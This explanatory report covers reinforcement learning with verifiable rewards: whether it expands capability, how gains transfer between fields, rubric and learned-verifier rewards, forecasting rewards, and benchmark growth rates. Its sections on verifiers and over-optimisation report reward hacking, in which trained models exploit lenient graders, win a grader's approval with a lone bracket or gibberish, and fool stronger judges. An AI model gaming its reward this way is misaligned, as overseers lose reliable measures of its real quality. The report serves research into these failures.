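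One way to help a model solve more problems is to show it a few solutions from a stronger model. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, looked for problems that a model solved rarely or not at all in 256 attempts. In each of three rounds, they gave the model a stronger model's solutions to 20 such problems before continuing with RLVR. Average pass@256 across five models ended 9.8 points above the base models, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. This fits the earlier point that GRPO has nothing to reinforce when every attempt in a group fails. However, the gain depended on having a teacher that could already solve the problems.

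### Why reliability matters more on long tasks

Time horizons measure success on single attempts, so a model's horizon can grow even if RLVR only makes it more reliable. Suppose a task has many steps, one mistake ruins the result, and training raises the chance of getting each step right from 95% to 99%. The longest task the model completes half the time then grows from about 13 steps to 69, even though the model could already do every step before training.

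On a 69-step task, the untrained model still succeeds about 3% of the time, which gives it an 85% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts, so a pass@64 test would show only a modest improvement from training. On a 500-step task, the trained model succeeds about once in 150 attempts and the untrained model about once in 140 billion, so training has, for practical purposes, produced a new ability. These figures exaggerate the gap because real agents can notice and repair mistakes, but the difference between reliability and new ability does fade as tasks get longer.

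In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this idea with a search tool. Some of their questions required two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. They trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model with reinforcement learning on 200 questions, then gave it 64 attempts at each test question, with up to five rounds of searching per attempt. It solved 81 of 100 sequential questions, compared with 77 for the base model and 73 for a model trained by imitation on the same questions.

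Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expands what agents can do on sequential tasks, where later steps depend on earlier ones, but their counts are too small to give this much support. The trained model gained five sequential questions and lost one. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven in either direction would occur about 22% of the time. The model also made a net gain of four on questions whose two searches were independent. Pooling both types gives ten gains and two losses, which is better evidence that training expanded what the model can do, but not that it helped more on sequential tasks.

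The dispute also affects whether RLVR should create a level gap or a growth gap. If RLVR mostly makes existing solutions more reliable, it can improve each base model only so much. After that, further growth has to come from better base models, which should help other fields too, so code and mathematics would keep a roughly steady lead. A growth gap is more plausible if longer training keeps expanding the range of problems a model can solve, or if small gains in reliability keep adding up over longer tasks. The pass@k experiments don't settle this, because nearly all of them use short problems.

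### Transfer between checkable fields

If training on mathematics made models better at everything, RLVR could speed up progress without opening a gap between tasks that are easy to check and tasks that aren't. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) tested how far gains spread using Guru, a collection of 92,000 checkable problems in six fields. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on one field at a time, using 3,000 problems from each.

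Models improved at mathematics, code and science after training on other fields. They improved little at logic puzzles, predicting a program's output and answering questions about tables unless they trained on those tasks. Cheng, Hao and colleagues suggest that pretraining had already covered mathematics, code and science well, so almost any reasoning practice could bring out what the model knew. Training on other fields helped much less with AIME problems and recent competition programming than with simpler mathematics and code.

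Training on one kind of problem can also worsen performance on another. When Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained the seven-billion-parameter model on harder mathematics problems instead of the full mix, its AIME score rose from 15.8% to 21.7%, but its score on simple programming exercises fell from 82.3% to 73.1%.

Logic puzzles are an especially clear case of skills failing to spread. On Zebra puzzles, which ask who lives in which house given a list of clues, the seven-billion-parameter model trained on all of Guru scored 39.4%. Two models of the same size, trained by other teams mainly on mathematics, scored 1% or less. Scores that low may partly reflect badly formatted answers. Still, a program can check a Zebra puzzle as easily as a competition mathematics answer, so a checkable task does not always benefit from training on other checkable tasks.

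Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, reached a more optimistic result about reinforcement learning. They tested more than 20 public reasoning models and found that most of those that did well in mathematics had not carried their gains over to other fields, though models trained with reinforcement learning did so more than models trained by imitation. Because the public models differed in many other ways, Huan and colleagues then trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics alone using each method. The imitation version learned from a larger model's step-by-step solutions, and the other received only a reward for correct answers.

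| Test | Base model (%) | Reinforcement learning (%) | Imitation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, mathematics | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| ACPBench, planning | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| CoQA, questions in a conversation | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
| IFEval, following instructions | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |

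The programming gain is good evidence of transfer, since the model trained only on mathematics and the imitation version got worse at programming. The planning gain is larger but harder to interpret. Imitation improved planning slightly more, so the gain did not depend on rewards from a verifier. The base model's low score of 10.7% may also be partly due to not presenting its answers properly. Instruction following, which is closer to everyday use, barely improved.

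The result also depends on the model. Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B on mathematics problems from the same project. Both models improved at mathematics, but on many other tests one got better while the other got worse. When they added 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training, it improved at programming, but the gains still did not spread to every field.

### Transfer to conversation and agent tasks

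Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, provide some of the strongest evidence both for transfer to open-ended work and for its limits. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts each, changing only the prompts and the source of the reward. The first copy was trained on competition mathematics, with an answer checker. The second was trained on varied questions from the web, mostly scientific, and a small model compared its answers with a key. The third was trained on ordinary chat requests, and a grader trained on human preferences scored its replies. A separate language model then judged how often each copy's replies beat a reference model's on two sets of open-ended requests, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard.

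| Training | MATH500, mathematics (%) | HumanEval, programming (%) | AlpacaEval (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, answer checker | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Web questions, answer checker | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Chat requests, learned grader | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on mathematics alone, with a checker, improved the model's open-ended replies. It produced about 45% of the gain from chat training on AlpacaEval and about 71% on Arena-Hard. Any extra training might help a base model answer requests, but training it to imitate mathematics solutions raised its AlpacaEval score only to 5.2%.

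The improvement then seemed to level off. An existing model trained on 46 times as many checkable web questions reached only 30.3% on AlpacaEval. All the scores were lower with a different judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, but chat training still scored 21.9% compared with 8.9% for mathematics. Yin and colleagues found the same gap with an eight-billion-parameter model.

Gains also spread in the other direction, from chat to checkable problems. Chat training, which used no answer key, improved ordinary mathematics and programming almost as much as mathematics training did. The mathematics-trained model scored slightly higher on AIME problems, averaging 14.3% against 11.7% for the chat-trained model, and led by more on MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, with 61.1% against 56.4%. At this small scale, much of the improvement in checkable fields seems to come from bringing out general abilities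 that the model already had, which fits the pretraining explanation. Accurate checks may matter more once training has brought out those abilities.

For long agent tasks, the best evidence of transfer comes from training on related skills. *Beyond Reward Engineering* (2026) describes a four-billion-parameter agent trained with reinforcement learning to reason over very long texts. After 50 steps, its score rose by 4.8 points on GAIA, a test of general assistants, and by 7 points on BrowseComp, which requires persistent web searching. Both tests often involve long retrieved documents, so they overlap a good deal with the training.

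*Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) reports gains that spread further. Training a 27-billion-parameter model on records of long terminal sessions also improved its customer service, by 5.5% on airline requests and 2.6% on retail requests. But the model learned from recorded sessions rather than from a verifier's scores, so this is weaker evidence about RLVR.

By contrast, *MobileLLM-R2* (2026) compares kinds of training data in a 2.5-billion-parameter model. On a test of agent work, the model scored 0.0% with long reasoning problems alone, 25.4% with agent data alone and 27.0% with both. The comparison doesn't test RLVR in particular, but it suggests that a small model can become good at solving a problem in one long answer without learning to work through a task with tools. Customer service and terminal work at least both involve acting, reading the result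 and deciding what to do next.

### Limits of the experiments

Except for DeepSeek's own, the models in the controlled comparisons have at most 32 billion parameters, and the training runs are short. Each of Yin and colleagues' runs on the four-billion-parameter model took about three hours on eight graphics chips. Larger models may respond differently. Cheng, Hao and colleagues found that their seven-billion-parameter base model caught up with its trained version on AIME problems when given 64 attempts at each problem, while the 32-billion-parameter base model never did. But Yue and colleagues saw a base model of that size overtake its trained version on other mathematics problems, so size alone doesn't explain the difference.

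The tasks are also far shorter than the main ones in the debate over time horizons. AIME contestants get three hours for 15 problems, or about 12 minutes each. Yin and colleagues limited training answers to 3,072 tokens (pieces of words), or a few pages of text. None of the experiments timed people on the test tasks, so their percentages can't be converted into time horizons.

Most tests of transfer also have answer keys. Huan and colleagues scored even their conversation and instruction-following tests automatically. Improvement on such tests shows that skills can spread from one kind of checkable question to another, but this is weak evidence about work such as choosing a research direction. AlpacaEval is closer to open-ended work, but its judge only compares single replies. If a user asks for business advice, the judge can prefer a clear and sensible answer, but nobody checks whether the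 advice works.

Finally, testing a model only before and after training doesn't show how its gains continue over time, which is what a growth gap concerns. Cheng, Huang and colleagues came closest to measuring this. They fitted curves to scores from the first 200 steps of training on mathematics, with and without added code, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the total computing power used. The curves predicted later mathematics scores well but were less reliable for programming and planning, so even within one run, a smooth trend in mathematics was a poor guide to how steadily other skills would improve.

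## Training experiments: rewards for work with no answer key

In Yin and colleagues' comparison, the model trained on chat requests with a learned grader improved far more at open-ended requests than the one trained on mathematics. So developers can try to build graders for hard-to-check work instead of waiting for skills to spread from checkable fields. If they succeed, the lead of code and mathematics may be temporary.

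### Rubric rewards

A rubric reward works like an exam mark scheme, with a language model as the examiner. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, applied it to medical and science questions. For each question, a strong model read a reference answer and wrote 7 to 20 criteria, labelling each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The researchers gave these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. During training, GPT-4o-mini decided which criteria an answer met, and the reward was the weight of those criteria divided by the total weight:

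r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here w is a criterion's weight, and c is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if not. If the only criterion is "matches the answer key", the formula gives the ordinary RLVR reward.

One question in the dataset asks how much sodium bicarbonate a man with severe acidosis should get in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidosis too quickly is dangerous. The table shows how two invented answers score on the question's rubric. Answer A calculates 780 units from the patient's results, calls the acidosis severe and recommends the full dose. Answer B recommends 150 units and explains the danger, but shows no working.

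| Criterion (shortened) | Weight | A, strict marking | A, lenient marking | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the dose formula correctly | 1.0 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 units | 1.0 | No | No | Yes |
| Explains why the first dose is partial | 0.7 | No | No | Yes |
| Shows the working, then lowers the dose for safety | 0.7 | No | Yes | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and test results | 0.7 | Yes | Yes | No |
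| Says the acidosis is severe and needs caution | 0.3 | No | Yes | No |
| Mentions the risk of correcting too quickly | 0.9 | No | No | Yes |
| Reward | 5.3 in total | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.49 |

The safe answer scores higher under strict grading, but A, the dangerous answer, scores higher if a lenient grader gives it full credit for the two criteria it only half meets. GRPO would then make dangerous answers more likely.

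In the best-performing version, the grader read the whole rubric and gave a single mark out of ten, instead of calculating a score from separate criteria. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with marking criteria written by doctors, a model trained this way scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than one trained with a grader that had no rubric. GPT-4o-mini marked both the training answers and the test, so the gain may partly reflect the model learning to write answers that GPT-4o-mini marks highly.

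Good rubrics still depended on experts. On 1,000 HealthBench conversations kept out of training, models scored 35.9% after training with machine-written rubrics based on reference answers, 34.8% with human-written rubrics, and 32.0% with machine-written rubrics created without reference answers. Models scored 23.9% when the grader used in training had neither a rubric nor a reference answer.

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a successor that needs no reference answers, human ratings or stronger model. A model wrote eight stories for each prompt, and a frozen copy of the original model compared them in pairs on one criterion at a time, such as plot. A story that won five of its seven comparisons earned 5/7. Comparisons help because a grader might give eight similar stories the same mark, leaving GRPO nothing to learn from, but could still choose between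 two of them. Every 100 steps, the researchers added a new criterion, which took half the total weight while the older ones shared the rest.

Three professional annotators preferred the trained four-billion-parameter model's stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, the new method reached a win rate of about 75% against the original model after 1,300 steps, while training on a fixed rubric levelled off at 55–65%. The new method also raised the HealthBench score by 14.6%, compared with 8.3% for the fixed rubric. With Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge, however, the trained model won 59.2% of comparisons and scored slightly lower than the original against a writing benchmark's own rubric. Training raised its win rate against an untrained 14-billion-parameter model from 1.8% to only 27.9%.

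Researchers have also tried rubrics on work close to choosing a research direction. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) used a language model to extract research goals and ten-item rubrics from published papers. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to write a plan for each goal, while a frozen copy of the model marked the plans against rubrics that the planning model never saw. When 25 machine learning experts compared plans for 100 goals from before and after training, they preferred the trained model's plans 70% of the time and gave them an average mark of 7.9 out of ten, up from 7.3. Training on medical goals also improved machine learning plans by 15%, according to a jury of frontier models, so skills can transfer between hard-to-verify fields too.

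This is encouraging for planning, but the model never had to choose the goal, and nobody carried out the plans. A rubric taken from a published study can show whether a plan includes what that study needed, but not whether a different study would have been more useful.

### Learned verifiers

Some questions have a correct answer that simple rules can't recognise, because people can word it in many ways. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that rules could check only about 45% of exam questions across a broad range of subjects. They used college questions in fields such as medicine, law and economics, each with an expert-written answer. A 72-billion-parameter model judged whether attempts matched those answers, and the researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter grader on 160,000 of its judgements.

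After training on 100,000 questions, a model rewarded by the small grader answered 35.0% of the test questions correctly, compared with 16.9% for a model rewarded by rules. The rule-rewarded model had scored 26.2% after 20,000 questions, so more training with a poor check made it worse. Because the questions and the starting model were the same, this is good evidence that better checking speeds up learning. The 72-billion-parameter model used to train the grader also scored the test, which may have favoured the grader-rewarded model, though its judgements agreed closely with GPT-4o's.

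That grader still needs an expert's answer to compare with. A grader without one has to find the mistakes itself, and Shi and Jin (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a grader called Heimdall to do this. They collected 16 solutions to each competition problem and used answer keys to label each solution right or wrong. Heimdall reasoned through a solution step by step and gave a verdict, then received a reward of +1 if the verdict matched the label and −1 if it didn't. The researchers left out problems whose solutions were all right or all wrong, because the grader could have learned to judge how hard a problem looked instead of checking the solution.

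Training raised Heimdall's accuracy at judging solutions to AIME 2024 problems from 62.5% to 94.5%. Taking a majority vote over many verdicts raised it to 97.5%, and to 96.0% on AIME 2025, which is the fairer test because the researchers had used the 2024 problems to choose the final version. Human experts also found that Heimdall caught most of the flaws in a set of difficult proofs, although it had trained only on questions with a final answer. So a developer can train a grader with answer keys and then use it on work that has none, but proofs are still mathematics and so are much closer to Heimdall's training questions than business advice is.

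A grader can also give the right score for a bad reason. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) reduces this problem by adding a second grader, trained on experts' marks, to check whether the faults the first one names are real. The second grader's average rating of the first one's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the first one's accuracy in scoring proofs stayed the same.

*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) combines a similar second check with a stricter rule, under which a proof must pass eight separate readings. Suppose 95% of sound proofs and 70% of flawed ones pass a single reading. If the readings' errors were independent, 66% of sound proofs and only 6% of flawed ones would pass all eight. The difference between the two rates, which sets the strength of the training signal, would rise from 0.25 to 0.61. The full system scored 82.1 on F1, which counts both missed and wrongly flagged cases, and clearly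 beat GPT-5.5.

A grader that is accurate on a fixed set of answers can still fail when it supplies the rewards in training. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) describes a small grader, specially trained to check mathematics, that did well on a fixed set. When it was used to reward a model, the model learned to submit a single opening bracket or a long string of meaningless text, which the grader accepted. The model's real accuracy fell and training collapsed. Training did not collapse with a rule-based checker or with a grader without the special training.

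### Rewards that arrive later

Time eventually provides an answer key for some questions. Nobody can check a forecast of next month's election today, but next month anyone can. To turn the result into a reward, developers often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome:

B = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. If the true probability of the event is q, the average score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest when p equals q, so a model can't improve its average score by exaggerating.

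Developers can train a model to forecast without waiting for new outcomes by using past events and hiding everything published afterwards. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model this way in *Future-as-Label*. The training improved its Brier score by 27% and halved the gap between its stated probabilities and how often events happened. The trained model also beat a Qwen model seven times its size.

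In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) let the model search for its own evidence on more than 2,100 settled questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The model's calibration improved by 30–40%, and it finished ahead of all four frontier models tested, including Claude Opus 4.5. It also learned to search less, going from 3.8 searches per attempt to 2.25. The method depends on filters that block later articles, since a leaked result would let the model earn its reward by looking up the answer.

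*FutureWorld* (2026) describes a live system that trains models to forecast events that haven't happened yet. It stores each forecast and the steps that led to it, adds the reward once the outcome is known, and then updates the model. Three open models improved over successive rounds, though each update relied on forecasts from an older version of the model.

Luck is a bigger problem in forecasting than in mathematics. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, and a model's eight forecasts range from 50% to 90%. One time in five the event doesn't happen, and GRPO then rewards the 50% forecast most. More forecasts on the same question don't help, because they are all scored against the same outcome. Only more questions average out the luck, and the supply of well-recorded events is limited.

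Unlike most hard-to-verify work, forecasting also lets one recorded outcome score any number of attempts, because a forecast that is only written down doesn't change the event. Somebody has to try a new business strategy or research direction before it can be scored. Goel and colleagues avoided rewards from real experiments because experiments are slow and expensive, fields such as medicine lack realistic simulators, and letting a poorly trained model learn from its mistakes in those fields would raise ethical problems.

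### When the score rises and quality falls

All these rewards are proxies for something the developer cares about more. Over-optimisation happens when training keeps raising the grader's score after quality, as careful people would judge it, has stopped improving or begun to fall.

Motwani and colleagues give a formula that helps explain it. If a grader chooses between two of a model's answers, the expected gain in quality over picking one at random is:

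gain = D × J

D is the average difference in quality between the two answers. J is the grader's chance of choosing the better answer, minus one half, with more weight given to pairs that differ more in quality. If answers differ by 0.2 on average on a scale from 0 to 1, and the grader picks the better one 70% of the time, the gain is 0.2 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.04. The researchers proved that one small training step raises average quality in proportion to this gain.

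During training, D shrinks as the model's answers become more alike. J shrinks as the model fixes the faults the grader can detect and leaves the ones the grader misses. If the model finds answers that the grader overrates, J becomes negative and further training makes the answers worse.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured this in models trained to answer medical questions. GPT-4o-mini marked a seven-billion-parameter model's answers against rubrics, and three frontier models checked the marks. Every 25 steps, the researchers examined the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly accepted. At first, all three checkers rejected 39% of these criteria. By the end they rejected 65%, so most of the apparent progress at that point was false. The model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step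 450, while GPT-4o-mini's marks kept rising. Wrongly accepted criteria also became more common with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters as training went on. The most common error was accepting a criterion with two requirements when the answer met only one, as the lenient grader did in the bicarbonate example.

A stronger grader, GPT-OSS-120B, largely fixed this. The share of false new credits stayed between 15% and 21%, and the HealthBench score was still rising at the end. But the rubrics then became the weak point. The three frontier models chose the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but chose the untrained model's on 78.4% when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. It is much easier to list the facts an answer should contain than all the ways it could mislead, and about 90%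 of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, while less than 9% rewarded avoiding mistakes or unwanted content.

The final judges in that experiment were models, which may miss the same flaws as the graders. Goel and colleagues' study includes some confirmation from human experts. As training went on, their grader gave the research plans better and better marks for cost and effort, while a stronger model gave them worse ones. The experts agreed with the stronger model, choosing the trained model's plan as more feasible only 36.4% of the time. The two graders' overall marks began to diverge at about step 120, so the researchers used the version from step 100.

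The same problem arose in different ways in other experiments. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model increasingly claimed that its answers met the rubric even when the required explanation was missing. By step 600, all eight answers got full marks in 41.2% of groups, so the rubric scores no longer distinguished between those answers. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, found that some parts of the rubric score fell systematically while the total rose. They reduced the problem by comparing answers separately on each aspect of quality.

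Motwani and colleagues tried another remedy, changing the criterion during training. When they trained models on one criterion alone, overall story quality peaked at around step 100, while performance on that criterion kept improving. Moving to a new criterion at that point let training continue for over 1,000 steps. Stopping early, as Goel and colleagues did, protects quality but gives up any further gains. It also requires a more reliable judge, and a company training the world's best model has no stronger model to use as one. Goel and colleagues say that such a company would need human experts instead, which brings back the cost that the automatic grader was meant to remove.

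### Does this narrow the gap?

The price of grading no longer looks like the main obstacle to training models on work with no answer key. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen models of up to eight billion parameters on medical, legal and financial questions, using graders that ranged from cheap open models to expensive commercial ones. Models trained with Gemma 4 26B, the best all-round cheap grader, scored on average one point below those trained with the best grader in each setting. Training with Gemma achieved 95% of the available improvement, and grading cost $0.45 per 1,000 tasks, compared with $133.20 for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers chose Gemma after seeing the results, so a developer choosing a grader in advance might do worse.

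Developers already use such rewards in large models. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a model trained with rule-based checks for code and logic, and with a grader that compares answers for work that has no key. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, reports that combining checkable and rubric rewards worked better than using either alone. Combining them would help with both checkable and uncheckable work, so it wouldn't necessarily narrow the gap between the two. Motwani and colleagues start from the view that this gap has widened as developers have used more reinforcement learning in checkable fields.

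The gap may well narrow as graders improve. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical tests, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the frontier panel on 83% of criteria and GPT-5 on 93%. Training with a stronger grader cut the loss of overall quality by more than half. Motwani and colleagues' method also worked better in larger models. Trained Qwen models beat their original versions 54.6% of the time at 0.6 billion parameters and 75.2% at 14 billion. If this continues, every advance in general ability will also produce a better grader, including advances from training on mathematics and code.

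The sceptical case is that a grader can reward only what it recognises. Better models make fewer marking errors, but Mahmoud and colleagues found almost the same mix of errors in their weak and strong graders. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which models trained against graders that reason before scoring also learned to fool the stronger judge, winning 89.6% of its creative writing comparisons. A developer relying on that judge would have mistaken this for excellent progress. Plesner and colleagues' results also show that a bad grader is hard to spot before training. On difficult medical questions, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B agreed with the frontier judges about equally well. Training with Gemma as the grader gave some of the best results, but an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model graded by Qwen3 8B ended up worse than before training.

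The gap could still keep growing if graders miss more as tasks get longer. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) hints at this. Frontier models graded research answers averaging 7,000 tokens more reliably than records of coding agents' work averaging 49,000 tokens. On the coding records, even the best grader fell 10.6 points short of perfect. But the two sets of tasks differ in more than length, and grading was less reliable in programming, where checking is supposed to be easy.

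## Growth rates on automatically scored benchmarks

Researchers need scores from several generations of models to see whether AI keeps improving faster in one field than in another, and most records that long come from automatically scored benchmarks.

### METR's comparison of fields

The widest comparison so far is METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, from July 2025. METR had found that horizons on its own software and research tasks doubled about every seven months from 2019, and perhaps every four months from 2024. To see whether other fields showed similar growth, it collected published scores on nine existing benchmarks and compared them with its own tasks and with data on Tesla's Full Self-Driving system.

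| Benchmark | Task | What checks the answer | Source of the human times |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing bugs in real software projects | The project's tests | Estimates for an engineer who knows the code |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming contest problems | Hidden tests | One researcher's typical times from interview practice |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | Answer key | The same researcher, timing himself on a sample |
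| Mock AIME | Harder competition mathematics | Answer key | The exam's three hours, divided among 15 questions |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | Multiple-choice key | Times noted by two experts |
| OSWorld | Operating a desktop computer | A script that inspects the result | Length of human demonstrations |
| WebArena | Errands on copies of websites | A script that inspects the result | Recordings of people doing the tasks |
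| Video-MME | Questions about videos | Multiple-choice key | Length of the video |
| RLBench | Moving objects with a simulated robot arm | The simulator | Length of the demonstrations |

METR could fit the success curve directly for benchmarks that published scores by question or by difficulty. It allowed for guessing, since a model that picks at random among four options gets a quarter of the questions right. Some benchmarks publish only an overall percentage, which many combinations of horizon and slope could produce. For these benchmarks, METR assumed the average slope on its own tasks, at which each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8, and searched for the horizon that reproduced the score.

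That assumption affects growth rates as well as levels. Suppose a programming benchmark has equal numbers of 8-, 20- and 40-minute problems, and the best score rises from 60% to 90% in a year. With METR's assumed slope, the horizon grows from about 31 minutes to four and a half hours, doubling in a little under four months. If the true slope is twice as steep, the horizon grows from about 26 minutes to 86 minutes, doubling in about seven months. METR found this kind of error when it tested the shortcut on LiveCodeBench. The true slope there is much steeper than the assumed one, and the shortcut made growth look too fast. On METR's own tasks, the shortcut's horizons were within a factor of two of the originals and usually within 25%.

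The human times are rough too. For Mock AIME, METR assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest, which makes the longest about 24 minutes. It then adjusted for how rarely people succeed. If only one contestant in ten solves a 24-minute question, ten contestants spend a total of 240 minutes for each correct answer, so the question counts as four hours. METR didn't make this adjustment for its own tasks, because many people failed those for reasons that don't apply to AI, such as not really trying. Its software horizons may therefore look too short compared with the mathematics ones. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, accounting for failed human attempts raised METR's software horizons by 28–47%.

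METR's results for software, mathematics and science questions were fairly similar, with horizons of about 50 to 200 minutes and doubling times of two to six months. Its own tasks were in the middle, with a horizon of about 100 minutes and a doubling time of about four months. The horizon on Mock AIME was among the fastest-growing, doubling about every three months.

Computer-use horizons on OSWorld and WebArena were 40 to 100 times shorter than horizons in the leading fields, which puts them at a few minutes or less, but they were growing at similar rates. METR describes computer use as about two years behind. That is consistent with a fiftyfold gap, which is 5.6 doublings, or about 23 months if the horizon doubles every four months.

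Tesla's system improved much more slowly. METR took the average distance between disengagements, when the driver takes over or the system gives up control, and converted it into driving time. If disengagements happen at random once an hour on average, the car's horizon is about 42 minutes, the time it has a 50% chance of lasting. Tesla's horizon doubled roughly every 20 months. At that rate it grows 2.3 times as long in two years, compared with 64 times for a field that doubles every four months.

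Video questions had no useful horizon. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67.4% about videos of 30 minutes to an hour. Extending that decline would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, which is a poor measure of the model's ability because a question about an hour of film may need no more steps than a question about a short clip. The problem was milder on GPQA, but the best models still did nearly as well on its longer questions as on its shorter ones, so METR couldn't measure their horizons reliably.

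### Different fields, similar checks

All nine benchmarks in METR's comparison are scored automatically, so they differ little in how hard the answers are to check. Even in computer use, a script can check whether an AI changed the right setting or ordered the right item about as easily as a test suite can check whether code works. The comparison covers very different fields, but we can't use it to learn how growth changes when answers become much harder to check.

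METR expects benchmarks to be easier than real work in the same field, partly because they are easy to score and so easy to improve on through reinforcement learning. It doesn't know how large the difference is. It also doesn't know whether time horizons on benchmarks are growing faster or are just longer, which matters most for forecasts of hard-to-verify work.

The computer-use result shows that a field's task horizons can be 50 times shorter than those in other fields and still grow about as fast, even where answers are easy to check. OSWorld examined 550 failures and found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of them, often after the agent had planned the right steps. Clicks can't be the whole explanation, since scores were also low on WebArena, where agents could read a page's underlying text and didn't have to find buttons in an image. Neither poor clicking nor poor navigation has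 much to do with how easy answers are to check.

This is weak evidence for a general rule about fields that start behind. OSWorld has only overall scores and rough estimates of how long its tasks take humans, and METR had almost no other fields with short horizons, so METR couldn't tell whether such fields usually catch up, stay equally far behind or stop improving.

Doubling times also differ by a factor of three within the leading group, even though answers in all of its fields are easy to check. Some of that difference is measurement error. If task horizons doubled every eight months in a hard-to-check field and every four months in code, the difference would be no larger than the spread METR found using only automatically scored benchmarks. Ease of checking would be a convincing explanation only if horizons grew more slowly in several hard-to-check fields.

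Tesla's self-driving system shows the clearest growth gap in the study, but it is a poor test of whether verifiability affects growth. Drivers judge the system every time they take over, with almost no extra effort. The more obvious obstacle is that the car has to drive on real roads, and as it improves, it must drive further to reveal each new failure. The data are also limited, because volunteers report them and drivers may use the system only where they expect it to work. METR thinks that the rival company Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla, so slow progress at Tesla may not mean slow progress in self-driving as a whole.

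METR found no field in which growth was clearly slower than exponential. The choice of benchmarks weakens this evidence, because researchers tend to build a benchmark when they expect models to start making progress on it. The benchmarks also mostly leave out the skills needed for management and nursing, which METR names as the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

### Did reinforcement learning speed up the trend?

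Another way to look for an effect of easy checking is to follow the same measures through the period when developers began using RLVR heavily. Epoch AI's acceleration study did this with four measures: METR's time horizon; the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks; a mathematics index built from competition and research-level questions; and results on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems.

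Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date. It tested each curve by fitting it to the earlier data, predicting the next six months, and then repeating this with one more data point. The data favoured acceleration on every measure except WeirdML. Across the other three, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. METR's horizons were on a logarithmic scale, so a trend twice as steep means the doubling time is half as long.

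Several smoothly accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the curve with a break in late 2024. Progress may therefore have sped up gradually, in which case no single change at that time has to explain it. Even if there was a break, its timing wouldn't show whether reinforcement learning caused it, because models were also thinking longer before each answer as reinforcement learning grew.

These changes should affect benchmark results somewhat differently. Longer thinking should help on both familiar and unfamiliar problems. It might cause a jump in time horizons, followed by faster growth only if thinking time keeps increasing. RLVR should help most on tasks that resemble the training problems. But if it improved reasoning in general, its effects would be hard to distinguish from those of longer thinking.

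WeirdML is as easy to score as the other measures but showed no acceleration. In one task, a model receives 1,000 examples, each with 512 points scattered over a square. Some points trace a circle, a square, a triangle, a pentagon or a star, and the rest are noise. The model has to write a program that learns to recognise the shape, and the score is the program's accuracy on new examples. The model can submit five programs, each with a two-minute limit on an old graphics chip, and can't use outside tools.

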